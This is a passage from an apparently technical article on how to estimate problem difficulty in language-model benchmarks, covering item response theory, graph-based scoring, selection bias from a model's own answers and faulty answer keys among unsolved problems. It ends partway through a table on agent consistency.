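The objection holds when the table has gaps. Suppose only the models with abilities 2, 1 and 0 attempt one problem, only those with abilities 0, −1 and −2 attempt another, and one model solves each. Both problems have a solve rate of a third, but the Rasch model makes the first exactly two units harder, because the models that attempted it are two units stronger. The evaluator can know this difference only if shared problems link the two sets of models, either directly or through other models, so that their abilities can be compared.

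It also holds when some problems separate strong from weak models better than others do. The two-parameter model gives each problem a discrimination, a, which sets the steepness of its curve:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

With a discrimination of 2, a model one unit above the problem's difficulty succeeds 88% of the time instead of 73%. With a discrimination near 0, strong models do hardly better than weak ones. The part of the likelihood that contains the answers to problem i becomes exp(aᵢ(Σ xθⱼ − cᵢbᵢ)). This includes the sum of the solvers' abilities as well as their number, so two problems with the same count can now have different difficulties.

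In *Lost in Benchmarks?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a word problem about converting Italian lire to dollars has a high discrimination, 2.62, and a question that asks how to continue "A girl is talking outside in her yard" has a low one, 0.004. The second question's options include dropping a toy into a lake and showing off a trophy and a piece of skin, so it isn't surprising that stronger models have no advantage on it.

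Guessing is the third case. On a multiple-choice question, even a very weak model sometimes picks the right option, so the three-parameter model adds a minimum chance of success, g:

P = g + (1 − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

A question with four options has a g of 0.25. If its discrimination is 1, a model two units below its difficulty knows the answer 12% of the time but answers correctly 34% of the time. Only about 35% of that model's correct answers therefore come from knowledge, compared with 97% for a model two units above. The fitting procedure weights correct answers by these percentages. As a result, a question that only weak models answer correctly gets a higher difficulty estimate than one that only strong models answer correctly, even if both have the same number of correct answers.

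### Problems that only weak models solve

In the example with five language models, the Rasch model gives the same difficulty to a problem that only the two strongest solve and one that only the two weakest solve. However, the second pattern is about 400 times less probable, because the ratio of the two likelihoods is exp(3) / exp(−3). An evaluator should check a problem with the second pattern before putting it in a difficulty group, because the weak models may have guessed, or the answer key may be wrong, so that the strong models' correct answers count as errors.

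Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, found that many problems with low discrimination have wrong answer keys. They used the MMLU exam, in which other researchers had already identified labelling errors, to test a procedure that tends to avoid such problems. Samples of 100 questions chosen by the procedure contained 0.01 mislabelled questions on average, compared with 0.75 in random samples.

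To find suspicious problems without fitting a statistical model, an evaluator can compare the overall accuracy of the language models that solve each problem with that of the models that fail it. If the solvers are weaker on average, someone should check the answer key.

*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* applies a similar check to whole benchmarks. For pairs of models with different overall success rates, it calculates how often the stronger model does worse on an individual problem. This happens in 4% of comparisons on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and in 26% on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. Counting how many models solve a problem therefore probably loses more information about which ones solve it on MedQA, though some of those reversals must come from lucky guesses.

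### Difficulty scores from a graph

RankLLM, whose difficulty score barely changed when copies of weak models joined the panel, is one attempt to take account of which models fail. Its developers renamed the method Empirical Interaction Propagation (EIP) in a later version. It resembles PageRank, the algorithm that Google developed to rank web pages by the links between them, and it works as follows:

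1. Remove the problems that every model solves and those that none solves.
2. Give all models the same competency score and all problems the same difficulty score.
3. Divide each model's competency equally among the problems it fails. Each problem's new difficulty is the sum of the shares it receives.
4. Divide each problem's difficulty equally among the models that solve it. Each model's new competency is the sum of the shares it receives.
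5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the scores stop changing.

At each update, 85% of the score comes from these shares and the other 15% is spread evenly, which guarantees that the process settles on a single solution. With 30 models and 35,550 questions, Zhang and colleagues needed only about nine updates.

EIP divides each model's competency among the problems it failed. A strong model has more competency and fewer failures, so each of its failures adds more to a problem's difficulty. On one question that 15 of the 30 models failed, GPT-4o's failure contributed 33% of the difficulty that came from failures, and Llama-3.2-1B's contributed 1.3%. Unlike the Rasch model, EIP therefore distinguishes between problems with equal counts even when the table is complete.

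The definition is circular, since hard problems are those that competent models fail and competent models are those that solve hard problems. In a conference poster on *EIP*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues defend this circularity as the core of the design. It does no mathematical harm, because the scores converge, but convergence doesn't make them correct. If a wrong answer key makes all the strong models fail a question, EIP gives it a high difficulty score.

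Zhang and colleagues asked 20 people which of two questions was harder, for 70 pairs of questions. EIP agreed with the majority on 90.0% of the pairs, the plain count on 62.9% and the one-parameter model on 50.0%. On a complete table, the one-parameter model should order questions exactly as the count does, so the nine-pair gap between them must come from the handling of ties or from an imperfect fit. The one-parameter model's result is therefore poor evidence against item response theory. EIP's lead over the count is too large to be due to chance in a sample of 70 pairs, but it depended on a varied panel of models. When all the models were large, EIP's agreement fell to 38.6%.

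Zhang and colleagues also simulated five models. Two of them each solved 85 of 100 questions, but one solved five hard questions and ten medium ones, while the other solved four hard and eleven medium. EIP ranked the first higher, while the one-parameter model scored them equally because only a model's total matters in its likelihood. The designers of the simulation had decided that the first should rank higher, but whether one extra hard answer should outweigh one extra medium answer is a judgement about what the score is for.

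EIP's ranking of real models shows the risk of that judgement. Qwen2-0.5B, a very small model with 20.2% accuracy, ranks above DeepSeek-Chat-Lite, which has 30.5%, because it solved 5.5% of the hard questions and DeepSeek-Chat-Lite solved 2.4%. Lucky guesses could produce that difference, and EIP does not correct for guessing. It divides a problem's difficulty among the models that solve it, so a lucky guess on a hard question, which few models solve, earns a lot of credit.

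### How many parameters a panel can support

Zhou and colleagues went further than the three-parameter model and gave each problem a maximum chance of success as well, which they call feasibility:

P = g + (d − g) / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

If d is 0.6, even an extremely strong model solves the problem 60% of the time, perhaps because the question is ambiguous. Zhou and colleagues estimated the four parameters with two neural networks, one for the language models and one for the problems. They used 12 language models and 41,871 problems from 11 benchmarks.

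So 12 right-or-wrong answers have to determine four numbers for each problem. When Zhou and colleagues held back some of the answers, the four-parameter version predicted 80.0% of them correctly and the one-parameter version 79.5%. With older fitting methods, extra parameters brought no consistent gain.

The individual estimates need caution for the same reason. A four-option psychology question had a guessing rate of 0.75, three times the 0.25 expected from random guessing. Zhou and colleagues suggest that such values may mean the models saw the question in training. But their panel contained only four weak models, and the estimate could be similar if three of them simply knew the answer.

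*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* compared one-parameter and two-parameter models on 25 benchmarks, using a criterion that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. The one-parameter model scored better on 21, and on the other four the two-parameter fits were unreliable. This doesn't prove that all problems discriminate equally well, because most of the benchmarks had results from only 12 language models, which is very little data for estimating a separate slope for every problem. Even the panels of 51 language models in the earlier split-half test gave unstable estimates of discrimination.

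### Giving each model different problems

A fitted model is most useful when testers deliberately give language models different problems. Hofmann and colleagues fitted two-parameter models to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks. They then tested other language models adaptively, choosing each new problem according to the answers so far, as some computerised school exams do.

Their procedure picks the problem with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how much an answer is expected to reveal about ability. In the two-parameter model this is a²P(1 − P), so the best problems have a steep curve and a success probability near 50%. Every model would therefore tend to get about half of its problems right, whatever its ability. The share of correct answers would be useless for comparing models, but their results can be compared using the fitted difficulties.

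Hofmann and colleagues tested the procedure on versions of six models saved during training. With 100 problems per benchmark, the fluctuation between one version and the next was 6.1 on their scale, compared with 19.8 for accuracy on randomly chosen problems. Using the estimated ability to predict a model's rank on a second benchmark of the same skill reduced the average error from 16.9 places to 8.7.

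The reduction in noise came from choosing the problems adaptively. When Hofmann and colleagues chose 100 problems at random and only replaced accuracy with estimated ability, the fluctuation was still 17.8, although the error in predicted rank fell to 10.6. Earlier critics had called item response theory a "false promise" because it made results noisier. Hofmann and colleagues partly answered them by confirming the extra noise for two methods that use a fixed set of problems, but not for adaptive testing.

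Zhou and colleagues also selected problems by Fisher information, but gave every model the same ones. Among the strong models, agreement with rankings based on human preferences rose from 0.24 with all the problems to 0.90 with the best 1,000, where 1 is perfect agreement. But there were at most eight strong models to rank, so the whole improvement comes from a handful of pairs changing order.

Adaptive testing still depends on the original panel. Problems that no panel model solved all get the same maximum difficulty, so the procedure can't distinguish among them when testing a stronger model. Hofmann and colleagues recommend refitting regularly with newer models.

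### When to use the plain count

When every model has attempted every problem and the answers are hard to guess, the plain count is the better choice. Anyone can check it by hand, it requires no assumptions about the shape of a curve, and a Rasch model would put the problems in the same order. The count is also preferable when the panel is small, because a dozen models are too few to estimate discrimination reliably.

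Fitting a statistical model is worthwhile when the language models have answered different problems, when many correct answers come from guessing, or when the evaluator needs to predict how a language model will do on problems it hasn't tried. The one-parameter model is usually enough to handle missing results. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator can fix the guessing rate at one divided by the number of options instead of estimating it for each problem from a few answers. Estimating discrimination as well is worthwhile only with a panel of at least a hundred language models, and even then the evaluator should check the estimates by comparing those from two halves of the panel.

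## Keeping the evaluated model out of the definition of difficulty

Plain counts and fitted difficulties both come from the panel's answers, so a model on the panel influences the difficulty ratings used to evaluate it. Each mistake it makes lowers a problem's correct-answer count and pushes that problem towards the hard group. The model then scores badly on hard problems partly because its own mistakes made them count as hard.

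### How a model's own answers distort the groups

Suppose five models answer a large set of equally difficult problems, and each model has a 50% chance of solving each problem, independently of the others. The evaluator calls a problem hard if 0 or 1 models solve it, medium if 2 or 3 do, and easy if 4 or 5 do. For each problem, there are 32 equally likely combinations of right and wrong answers.

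| Group | Combinations | Answers | Correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard (0 or 1 correct) | 1 + 5 = 6 | 30 | 5 | 16.7% |
| Medium (2 or 3 correct) | 10 + 10 = 20 | 100 | 50 | 50.0% |
| Easy (4 or 5 correct) | 5 + 1 = 6 | 30 | 25 | 83.3% |

The models are interchangeable, so each one has the expected accuracies in the last column. A reader would see a 67-point gap between easy and hard problems, although no problem is harder than any other.

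Part of this effect appears in any response table. On problems that k of n models solve, the average accuracy of those n models is k/n, whatever the models and problems. The panel's average accuracy on hard problems therefore mostly reflects the cutoff the evaluator chose for "hard". The same arithmetic determines a majority vote's score when the evaluator groups problems by how many of the voters solve them.

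Now suppose the evaluator groups the problems separately for each model, using only the other four models' answers. In this example, each model's answers are independent of the other models' answers, so its expected accuracy is 50% in every group.

A problem that two of the five models solve shows where the missing correct answers went. A problem is "hard" for a model if 0 or 1 of the other four solve it, "medium" if 2 do, and "easy" if 3 or 4 do. This problem is therefore hard for the two models that solved it, since only one other model did, and medium for the three that failed it, since two others solved it. Over all 32 combinations of successes and failures, the five models' hard groups together now hold 50 answers, 25 of them correct.

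The distortion remains when problems differ in difficulty, as real ones do. If every model solves half of the problems 20% of the time and the other half 80% of the time, a model's accuracy on the hard group is 11.2% when the evaluator groups problems using all five answers and 21.9% when the evaluator leaves out the model's own. The second figure is slightly above the true 20% rate for the harder problems because a few of the easier ones land in the hard group by chance.

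The distortion matters most when a leaderboard includes both panel members and models outside the panel. In the coin-toss example, the five panel members score 16.7% on the hard group. A sixth model with the same ability that wasn't used to sort the problems would score 50%, so it would seem to have a 33-point lead on hard problems. New models are usually outside the panel, so this error would tend to exaggerate progress.

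### Lucky runs and lasting weaknesses

A model can fail a problem because of bad luck on one run or because it lacks the knowledge or skill. Suppose model A has a 50% chance of solving each problem, while model B always solves half of them and never solves the rest. Both score 50% on the benchmark. If the evaluator then keeps only the problems that each model missed, both score 0% on what remains.

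On a second run, A scores 50% on the problems it missed before, and B scores 0% again. A's improvement is regression to the mean, which means that results chosen for being unusually bad tend to be less extreme on retesting. The same applies to unusually good results, so A would also score only 50% on the problems it solved the first time.

B would fail the same problems on a second run, because it can't solve them. But its failures may be poor evidence of how hard the problems are. Another model with the same overall accuracy might solve a different half of the benchmark, and it would do no worse on the problems B failed than on the rest.

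Current models seem closer to B, because in the repeated programming tests by Zhou, Wen and colleagues they usually either passed all runs of a problem or failed all of them. Rerunning a model therefore removes only part of the distortion. The rest comes from weaknesses that persist across runs and that related models may share.

### Test sets built from one model's failures

Around 2020, developers often made a test harder by using a model, called the adversary, to find and remove easy examples. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined how this affected comparisons between models, using 18 language models and four tasks. Two tasks asked whether one sentence follows from another, and two were multiple-choice tests of common sense.

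Phang and colleagues filtered each task with AFLite, using each of the 18 models in turn as the adversary, and tested all 18 on every filtered version. AFLite takes the adversary's internal representation of each example, which is a list of numbers, and trains many simple classifiers to predict the answer from it. It removes the examples that most of the classifiers get right, then repeats the process on what is left.

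Stronger adversaries produced harder tests. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest adversary had filtered it. The models' ranking also changed with the adversary. Some of these changes were probably noise, because nearly all the scores on the filtered sentence tasks fell between 35% and 45%, so close together that a few answers can change a model's rank.

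When the adversary and the evaluated model came from the same pretrained model, the evaluated model typically fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The only exceptions were the weakest models, which could not fall any further. Noise does not explain this pattern. Phang and colleagues trained the evaluated copy separately from the one that did the filtering, so the penalty came from weaknesses that both had inherited from the pretrained model.

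Tests that people write to fool a particular model can have the same fault. For two rounds of the ANLI dataset, people wrote questions to fool RoBERTa-large, which later scored well below chance on both. This suggests that the writers had found questions that lead this model in particular to the wrong answer.

Phang and colleagues also found that stronger adversaries left more examples on which human annotators disagreed, so some of the added difficulty may come from doubtful labels. They advised against measuring a test's difficulty with the model used to build it.

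### Filtering with a panel

A panel reduces the influence of any one model, but related models can still have a lot of influence together. For *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran eight small models on the original MMLU exam and dropped the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly. Four of the eight were versions of Llama 2. If all four failed a question, at most four models could answer it correctly, so it stayed in the exam regardless of how the other models did.

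The filter probably did little harm to comparisons between the strongest models of the time, none of which were in the panel. GPT-4o led GPT-4-Turbo by 1 point on MMLU and by 9 on MMLU-Pro, though Wang and colleagues also added new questions and raised the number of options from four to ten. Comparisons between small models need more care. Gemma-7B, which was in the panel, scored 33.7%, and the filter could account for some or all of the gap between it and Llama-3-8B, which was not in the panel and scored 35.4%.

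Later benchmarks also filter questions this way. *LIME* (2024), a benchmark for models that process images, removes questions that at least six of ten models solve. *HeurekaBench* (2026) discards multiple-choice questions that both GPT-4o and Claude-4-Sonnet answer correctly, to reduce the chance that a system can answer from what it learned in training.

A panel of two models leaves a large bias against its own members. If each has an independent 50% chance of solving every question, a quarter of the questions are removed because both models solve them. Each model alone solves another quarter of the original questions, so it scores one third on those that remain, while an equally good model outside the panel would still score 50%.

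Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 expert questions, used a stricter rule. According to the University of Sydney (2026), its developers rejected any question that an AI model could answer at the time. The models used for screening were therefore bound to score badly at first. The highest score on Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* page is now 61.4%, by Claude Opus 5.5. Some of the rise since the first results would have occurred with any new model without the screening models' particular gaps.

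### Measuring the effect in OpenTWBench

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, published enough detail to measure how much a model's score changes when its own answers help select the questions. They ran seven models on 2,665 four-option questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one model missed. They then left out one model at a time, kept the questions that at least one of the other six missed, and scored the omitted model on those. The table gives the results for the six models they list.

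| Model | All 2,665 questions | Own answers used in selection | Own answers left out | Questions only this model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Large-675B | 83.9% | 74.6% | 75.4% | 17 |
| gemma-4-31B | 73.9% | 59.0% | 61.3% | 63 |
| Nemotron-Super-120B | 70.9% | 54.3% | 56.1% | 53 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 70.1% | 53.1% | 56.3% | 97 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 69.3% | 51.8% | 54.2% | 74 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 66.2% | 46.9% | 52.9% | 191 |

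The last column gives the number of questions that leave the selection when the model is removed. For 191 questions, Llama-3.3-70B was the only model that answered incorrectly, so they are in the published set only because of its mistakes. Excluding them raises its accuracy by 6 points. Mistral-Large gains less than a point when the questions only it missed are excluded. The six models together account for 495 such questions, or 29% of the published set.

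Discarding the 969 questions that all seven members solved subtracts 969 from each member's total, so it cannot change their ranking. A model outside the seven may have missed some of those questions, in which case discarding them gives it a relative advantage.

Huang and colleagues tested one model from outside the group, Qwen3.8-27B, whose accuracy fell from 72.0% on all the questions to 59.0% on the published set. These percentages imply that it solved about 95% of the 969 questions that all seven members solved. The drop is good evidence that the selected questions are harder, because Qwen would have scored about 72% on both sets if the members had missed questions purely by chance.

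But the selection did erase a small lead. On the full set, gemma-4-31B was 1.9 points ahead of Qwen, or about 51 questions, but the two are tied on the published set. The whole lead came from the 969 discarded questions, of which gemma-4-31B had solved all and Qwen about 918. Huang and colleagues describe the tie as evidence that the selection preserved the ranking.

They also conclude that the selection transfers to new models with almost no bias, because four of the six models, when left out, scored within 3 points of the other members' average. That comparison favours the left-out model, because the other members are still scored on questions chosen for their own mistakes. Llama-3.3-70B was about 8 points below the average of the other six on the full set, but only 1.8 points below on the questions selected using those six.

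The difficulty of the selected questions also changed quickly. Huang and colleagues fixed the panel on August 24, 2026, when its members scored between 46.9% and 74.6% on the published set. By October 14 they had tested 108 models, and 22 of them scored above that range, with a top score of 91.6%. Any difficulty label should therefore include the date and the models used to assign it.

### Humanity's First Exam

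Selecting questions that models get wrong can also affect a benchmark of easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measures how reliably models handle tasks that most people find simple, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The researchers ran five models four times on each candidate question and kept the question only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. Each question also had to be easy to explain, and a model's failure on it had to be surprising.

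That rule lets in many questions that models nearly always get right. If each of the five models has a 95% chance of answering correctly on each run, and the runs are independent, the question passes with a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Even at 99%, it passes 18% of the time. Runs of the same model tend to agree, so the true figures are probably lower.

The 95% questions also show regression to the mean. Those that pass average 92.2% accuracy on the 20 runs used to select them, but they would average 95% on new runs. Kelly and colleagues would therefore overstate the failure rate if they scored models on the selection runs.

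The final version of Humanity's First Exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that each family contains one original question and three variations. The main finding is that the five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but an average of only 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated runs and variations.

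GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result on that stricter measure, 92.4%. It was not one of the five models used for selection, so their lucky and unlucky runs do not directly affect its score. It may still share weaknesses with GPT-5.5, which was one of the five. The other four were two models each from Google and Anthropic, so only a model from a developer other than OpenAI, Google or Anthropic would have no model from its own developer in the panel.

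Kelly and colleagues filtered out questions that all five models reliably solved, so models should fail less often on a random sample of simple tasks than on the questions that remained.

### Leave-one-out grouping and its limits

Leave-one-out grouping takes the least computation of the remedies, since it needs no new runs. For each evaluated model, the evaluator removes that model's answer from every problem's count, divides the count by the number of remaining models, and sorts the problems by the resulting fraction. *FinExam-10K* groups its finance questions this way. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) applies the same principle to panels of language models that judge other models' answers, predicting each judge's decisions from the other judges' responses.

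The main drawback is that each model is evaluated on slightly different groups of problems. If only one of five models solves a problem, the problem counts as solved by none of the other four when that model is evaluated, but by one of four when any other model is evaluated. A strong model's hard group will therefore tend to be larger, because the models that define it are weaker on average.

In OpenTWBench, the sets for the six listed models ranged from 1,505 to 1,679 questions. Nemotron-Super scored higher than Gemma-3-27B on the full set, but Gemma scored 56.3% on its set and Nemotron 56.1% on another. The two models therefore changed places, although Huang and colleagues say that the ranking held everywhere.

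To compare two models fairly, the evaluator can leave both out and group the problems by how many of the remaining models solve them. Both models are then scored on the same groups. Comparing many models this way requires regrouping the problems for every pair, so a separate panel becomes more practical.

Grouping problems is also safer than deleting them. For Llama-3.3-70B, leave-one-out selection deletes the 191 questions that only that model missed, so its score excludes those failures. Leave-one-out grouping puts them in the model's easiest group, where they appear as mistakes on questions that every other model solved.

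The evaluator should not remove unanimous problems before the leave-one-out step. In the coin-toss example, suppose the evaluator has already dropped the problems that all five models or none of them solved. If the other four models all solved or all failed a remaining problem, the fifth must have done the opposite. Each model's expected accuracy is then 55.6% on the hard group and 44.4% on the easy group, so models seem to do better on harder problems.

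### Leaving out the whole family

Removing the evaluated model from the panel is not enough if a near-copy of it stays. Suppose two of the five coin-tossing models always give the same answers, and the evaluator leaves one out but keeps its copy among the four that sort the problems. At most one of the four succeeds in five of the possible combinations of right and wrong answers, and the copy is right in only one of those five. The evaluated model therefore scores 20% on the hard group, and it scores 50% on the medium group and 80% on the easy group. These figures are nearly as distorted as the original 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%.

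Leaving out both twins brings the expected accuracy back to 50% everywhere. Johnson and Helm (2026), in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, define three versions of this idea for systems that combine a model with a scaffold:

- Leave-one-system-out excludes only the evaluated system.
- Leave-one-family-out also excludes every system whose model is from the same family.
- Leave-one-harness-out excludes every system with the same scaffold, which they call a harness.

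They used these rules to predict the benchmark scores of 107 systems on SWE-bench Verified and 65 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks. The same rules suit difficulty groups. Someone judging a new model should exclude its family from the solve counts, and someone judging a new scaffold should exclude the other systems that use it.

Excluding a family makes the panel smaller and the counts noisier. If the evaluator left Llama 2 out of the MMLU-Pro panel, only four of the eight models would remain. Families also differ in size, so the groups should be based on the share of models that solve a problem rather than the number.

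Leaving out the evaluated model's family doesn't guarantee independence either. If errors are almost as correlated between families as within them, as they were among Kohli's judges, this removes little of the bias. Phang and colleagues found a large penalty for models with the same pretrained base, so the minimum is to exclude models that share the evaluated model's base.

### Separate runs for sorting and scoring

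If the evaluated model must be included in the sorting, using separate runs for sorting and scoring at least removes the effect of luck. The evaluator runs each model twice, sorts the problems by the first runs and scores the models on the second, then swaps the roles of the two runs and averages the scores. The coin-tossing models would then get 50% in every group. But if each model always solved the same random half of the problems, its second run would repeat its first, and the scores would again be 16.7%, 50% and 83.3%.

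In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024) divided 500 competition mathematics questions into five groups by one model's success rate on each. They drew 2,048 answers per question from that model to reduce the effect of luck on the grouping. The standard error of each rate is therefore at most 1.1 percentage points.

Snell and colleagues deliberately grouped questions using the model's own answers. They wanted to know how that model should use extra computing time, for example to revise one answer or to try many separate ones. The best choice depended on how hard that model found the question, so they could not have identified it with groups based on other models. But groups based on one model's answers cannot show whether a question is hard in general.

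Choosing the best strategy for each group can also inflate the score through luck. If ten strategies each have an independent 50% chance of solving each of 50 questions, the best of them will score about 61% on average. Snell and colleagues therefore split the questions in each group in half. They picked the best strategy on one half and measured it on the other, then did the reverse and averaged the two results. Splitting the questions corrects for luck in choosing the strategy, but it does not separate the runs used to sort the questions from the runs used to score them.

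### A separate panel or fresh problems

If the panel includes none of the models being evaluated, the groups are the same for every evaluated model, and the models' own answers don't affect them. Ding, Pan and colleagues (2025) did this in *AutoJudger* for models that process both images and text. They fitted Rasch difficulties using one set of models' answers, checked that none of those models would be evaluated, and kept the difficulties fixed while testing others.

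Using a separate panel means running more models, unless a public response table already covers the benchmark. It also leaves fewer models to compare, because evaluating the panel's members would require grouping the problems differently. Even if no model is in both sets, the panel may include close relatives of the evaluated models, so the evaluator should also check model families. The panel will usually be older than the models under evaluation, so the problems that few panel models solved may all be easy for the newer ones.

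None of these remedies can restore questions that a developer has deleted. If the full set of candidate questions is available, the evaluator can use that. Otherwise the only complete solution is to write new problems in the same way, without first checking whether a model can solve them. Comparing the original panel's accuracy on the old and new problems would then show how much of the apparent difficulty came from selection.

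Developers can also choose questions by a standard that does not involve models. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images, argues that the evidence that people can solve a task should not depend on how models do on it. Model failures then do not determine which tasks count as easy for people. The drawback is that a test may include many questions that every current model solves.

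## Inspecting the problems that almost no model solves

A universal failure is a problem that no model in the panel answers correctly. The problem may be very hard, or the benchmark may have a fault. A fault can also explain why only one or two models solve a problem, so an evaluator should inspect the lowest group before drawing conclusions from it.

### Faults that look like difficulty

The simplest fault is a wrong answer key. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) describes an arithmetic question about two neighbours who each eat four apples a day. Together they eat 240 apples in 30 days, but the key is 150, and 240 isn't among the options.

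Ambiguous wording has a similar effect. Another question in the same set is about a carriage ride with one free hour and three paid ones. The first paid hour costs 15 dollars, and each hour after that is "twice the cost". The total is 105 dollars if the price keeps doubling and 75 dollars if each later hour costs 30. The answer in the answer key is 75, but most models, including every frontier reasoning model, answered 105.

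Sometimes the question leaves out necessary information. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a question that asks for an energy to three decimal places but doesn't specify which convention to use, though the choice changes the result by a factor of four.

The scoring can also be wrong. In another physics question, a model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6). The reference answer was √6P/18, which is the same quantity, but the scoring program gave the model no credit.

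### Why better models raise the share of faults

Suppose 20 problems in a 1,000-problem benchmark have wrong answer keys, and no model ever gives the answers in those keys. An early panel of models leaves 200 problems unsolved, so the 20 with wrong keys make up 10% of them. A later panel solves 160 of the other 180, which leaves 40 unsolved, and the 20 with wrong keys now make up half.

Those wrong keys lower a perfect model's overall accuracy by only 2 points, but they have a much larger effect within a small group. If the hard group has 100 problems, including these 20, and a model solves 30, its accuracy there is 30%. Excluding the 20 problems with wrong keys would raise it to 30 out of 80, or 37.5%.

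Guessing adds to the effect on multiple-choice questions. A weak model that guesses among four options matches a wrong key a quarter of the time. If ten such models guess independently, there is only a 6% chance (0.75 to the tenth power) that none of them matches it. Strong models tend to agree on the true answer, so they rarely match a wrong key. As models improve, the number that solve a sound question therefore rises, while the number marked correct on a question with a wrong key falls toward zero.

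Ansari and colleagues had physicists check questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. The questions came from four recent physics benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Failed on every attempt | Faulty question or key | Scoring error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
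| **Total** | 250 | 143 | 95 | 12 |

Only 12 of the 250 failures (4.8%) were the model's own errors. All 250 failures came from one model. Among questions that every model in a panel fails, the share of faulty questions would probably be even higher, because a question that another model solves usually has a usable answer key.

Ansari and colleagues used 202 questions from HLE-Physics, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, and 86 of them (43%) were faulty. The exam's screening kept only questions that models failed. A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass that screening, so the screening probably increased the share of faulty questions in the exam.

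### Missing tables in FinExam-10K

The 10,198 questions in *FinExam-10K* come from preparation material for two professional qualifications, the CFA for investment analysts and the FRM for risk managers. CFA questions have three options and FRM questions have four.

The developers reached ten of the panel's 17 models through online services and ran the other seven on their own hardware. To stop the larger set from dominating, they averaged the solve rates of the two sets:

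score = ½ × (share of the 10 online models that are right + share of the 7 local models that are right)

Each local model therefore has about 1.4 times the weight of an online one. A question is hard if its score is at most one third, easy if it is at least two thirds, and medium otherwise. A plain average over all 17 models would put 95.8% of the questions in the same groups, so the weighting makes little difference.

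The groups also look reliable. Over 200 random splits of the panel, the two halves' difficulty scores had an average correlation of 0.821, which the Spearman–Brown formula converts to 0.902 for the full panel. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy both overall (85.29%) and on hard questions (34.68%). A reader could easily conclude that current models lack the reasoning for the harder parts of these exams.

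Many of the questions came from cases in which several questions share a text, table or chart. Splitting the cases into single questions had separated many of them from this material. The developers checked 30 questions from each group by hand and found that 1 easy, 5 medium and 17 hard questions lacked something needed to answer them. They then labelled the whole benchmark with an automatic tool, and one developer rechecked every hard question by hand.

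| Group | Questions | With all the information needed | Share incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 6,578 | 5,929 | 9.9% |
| Medium | 2,183 | 1,324 | 39.3% |
| Hard | 1,437 | 372 | 74.1% |
| **All** | 10,198 | 7,625 | 25.2% |

On the 372 complete hard questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 54.57%, again the best result. The improvement over 34.68% looks smaller than it is because the earlier figure uses leave-one-out groups, while the 372 questions come from groups that include each model's own answers. The two figures imply that Gemini solved at most 28% of the 1,065 incomplete hard questions, below the 32% or so expected from random guessing.

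The threshold helps explain why so many incomplete questions count as hard. If every model guesses on a three-option question, the expected score is one third, which is the upper limit of the hard group, so about half of such questions would fall in the hard group and nearly all the rest in the medium group.

The reliability of 0.902 did not indicate faults such as a missing table. The table is missing for models in both halves of the panel, so the question looks hard in both. Such faults can even raise reliability, because they make models fail on the same questions.

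Of the 188 questions that all 17 models missed, 141 were incomplete, which leaves 47 complete ones. Random guessing doesn't explain the 141. If the models had guessed independently, all 17 would have missed about one in 1,000 three-option questions and one in 130 four-option questions, or fewer than 20 of the 2,573 incomplete questions. The models probably tended to choose whichever option looked most plausible without the missing material. They may also have favored certain answer positions. The correct option was A for 44.7% of the 188 questions, compared with 29.9% of the whole benchmark, while the models chose B most often.

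Some real difficulty seems to remain, since only three of the 17 models beat the 30.4% expected from random guessing on the 372 complete hard questions. However, the scores are low partly because these questions were chosen for the panel's failures on them.

The figure of 372 is uncertain. In both the medium and hard groups, the final share of incomplete questions is above the 95% range estimated from the first hand-checked sample, so the later labelling probably applied a stricter standard. The person who rechecked the hard questions also knew which group they came from.

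The 47 remaining problems that no model solved may still be flawed. Reviewers with finance training checked every answer key before the models ran and corrected 36, but the later recheck covered only missing information.

### A finding that depended on the scoring rule

Scoring errors can reverse a conclusion about hard problems. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models as agents on 200 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Each agent could search for and read passages, and answered every question ten times.

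Mehta called an agent consistent on a question if its ten runs followed at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they followed four or more. Across all the questions, agents were right 82–87% of the time when consistent and 41–65% when inconsistent.

The pattern seemed to change in the hard group, the 36 questions with an average accuracy below 40% across the four agents. For these questions, the table gives each agent's accuracy when consistent minus its accuracy when inconsistent, in percentage points.

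| Model | Original scoring rule | Word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | −5.6 | +8.9 |
| GPT-5 | +8.9 | +16.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −5.8 | +9.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −4.2 | +11.5 |

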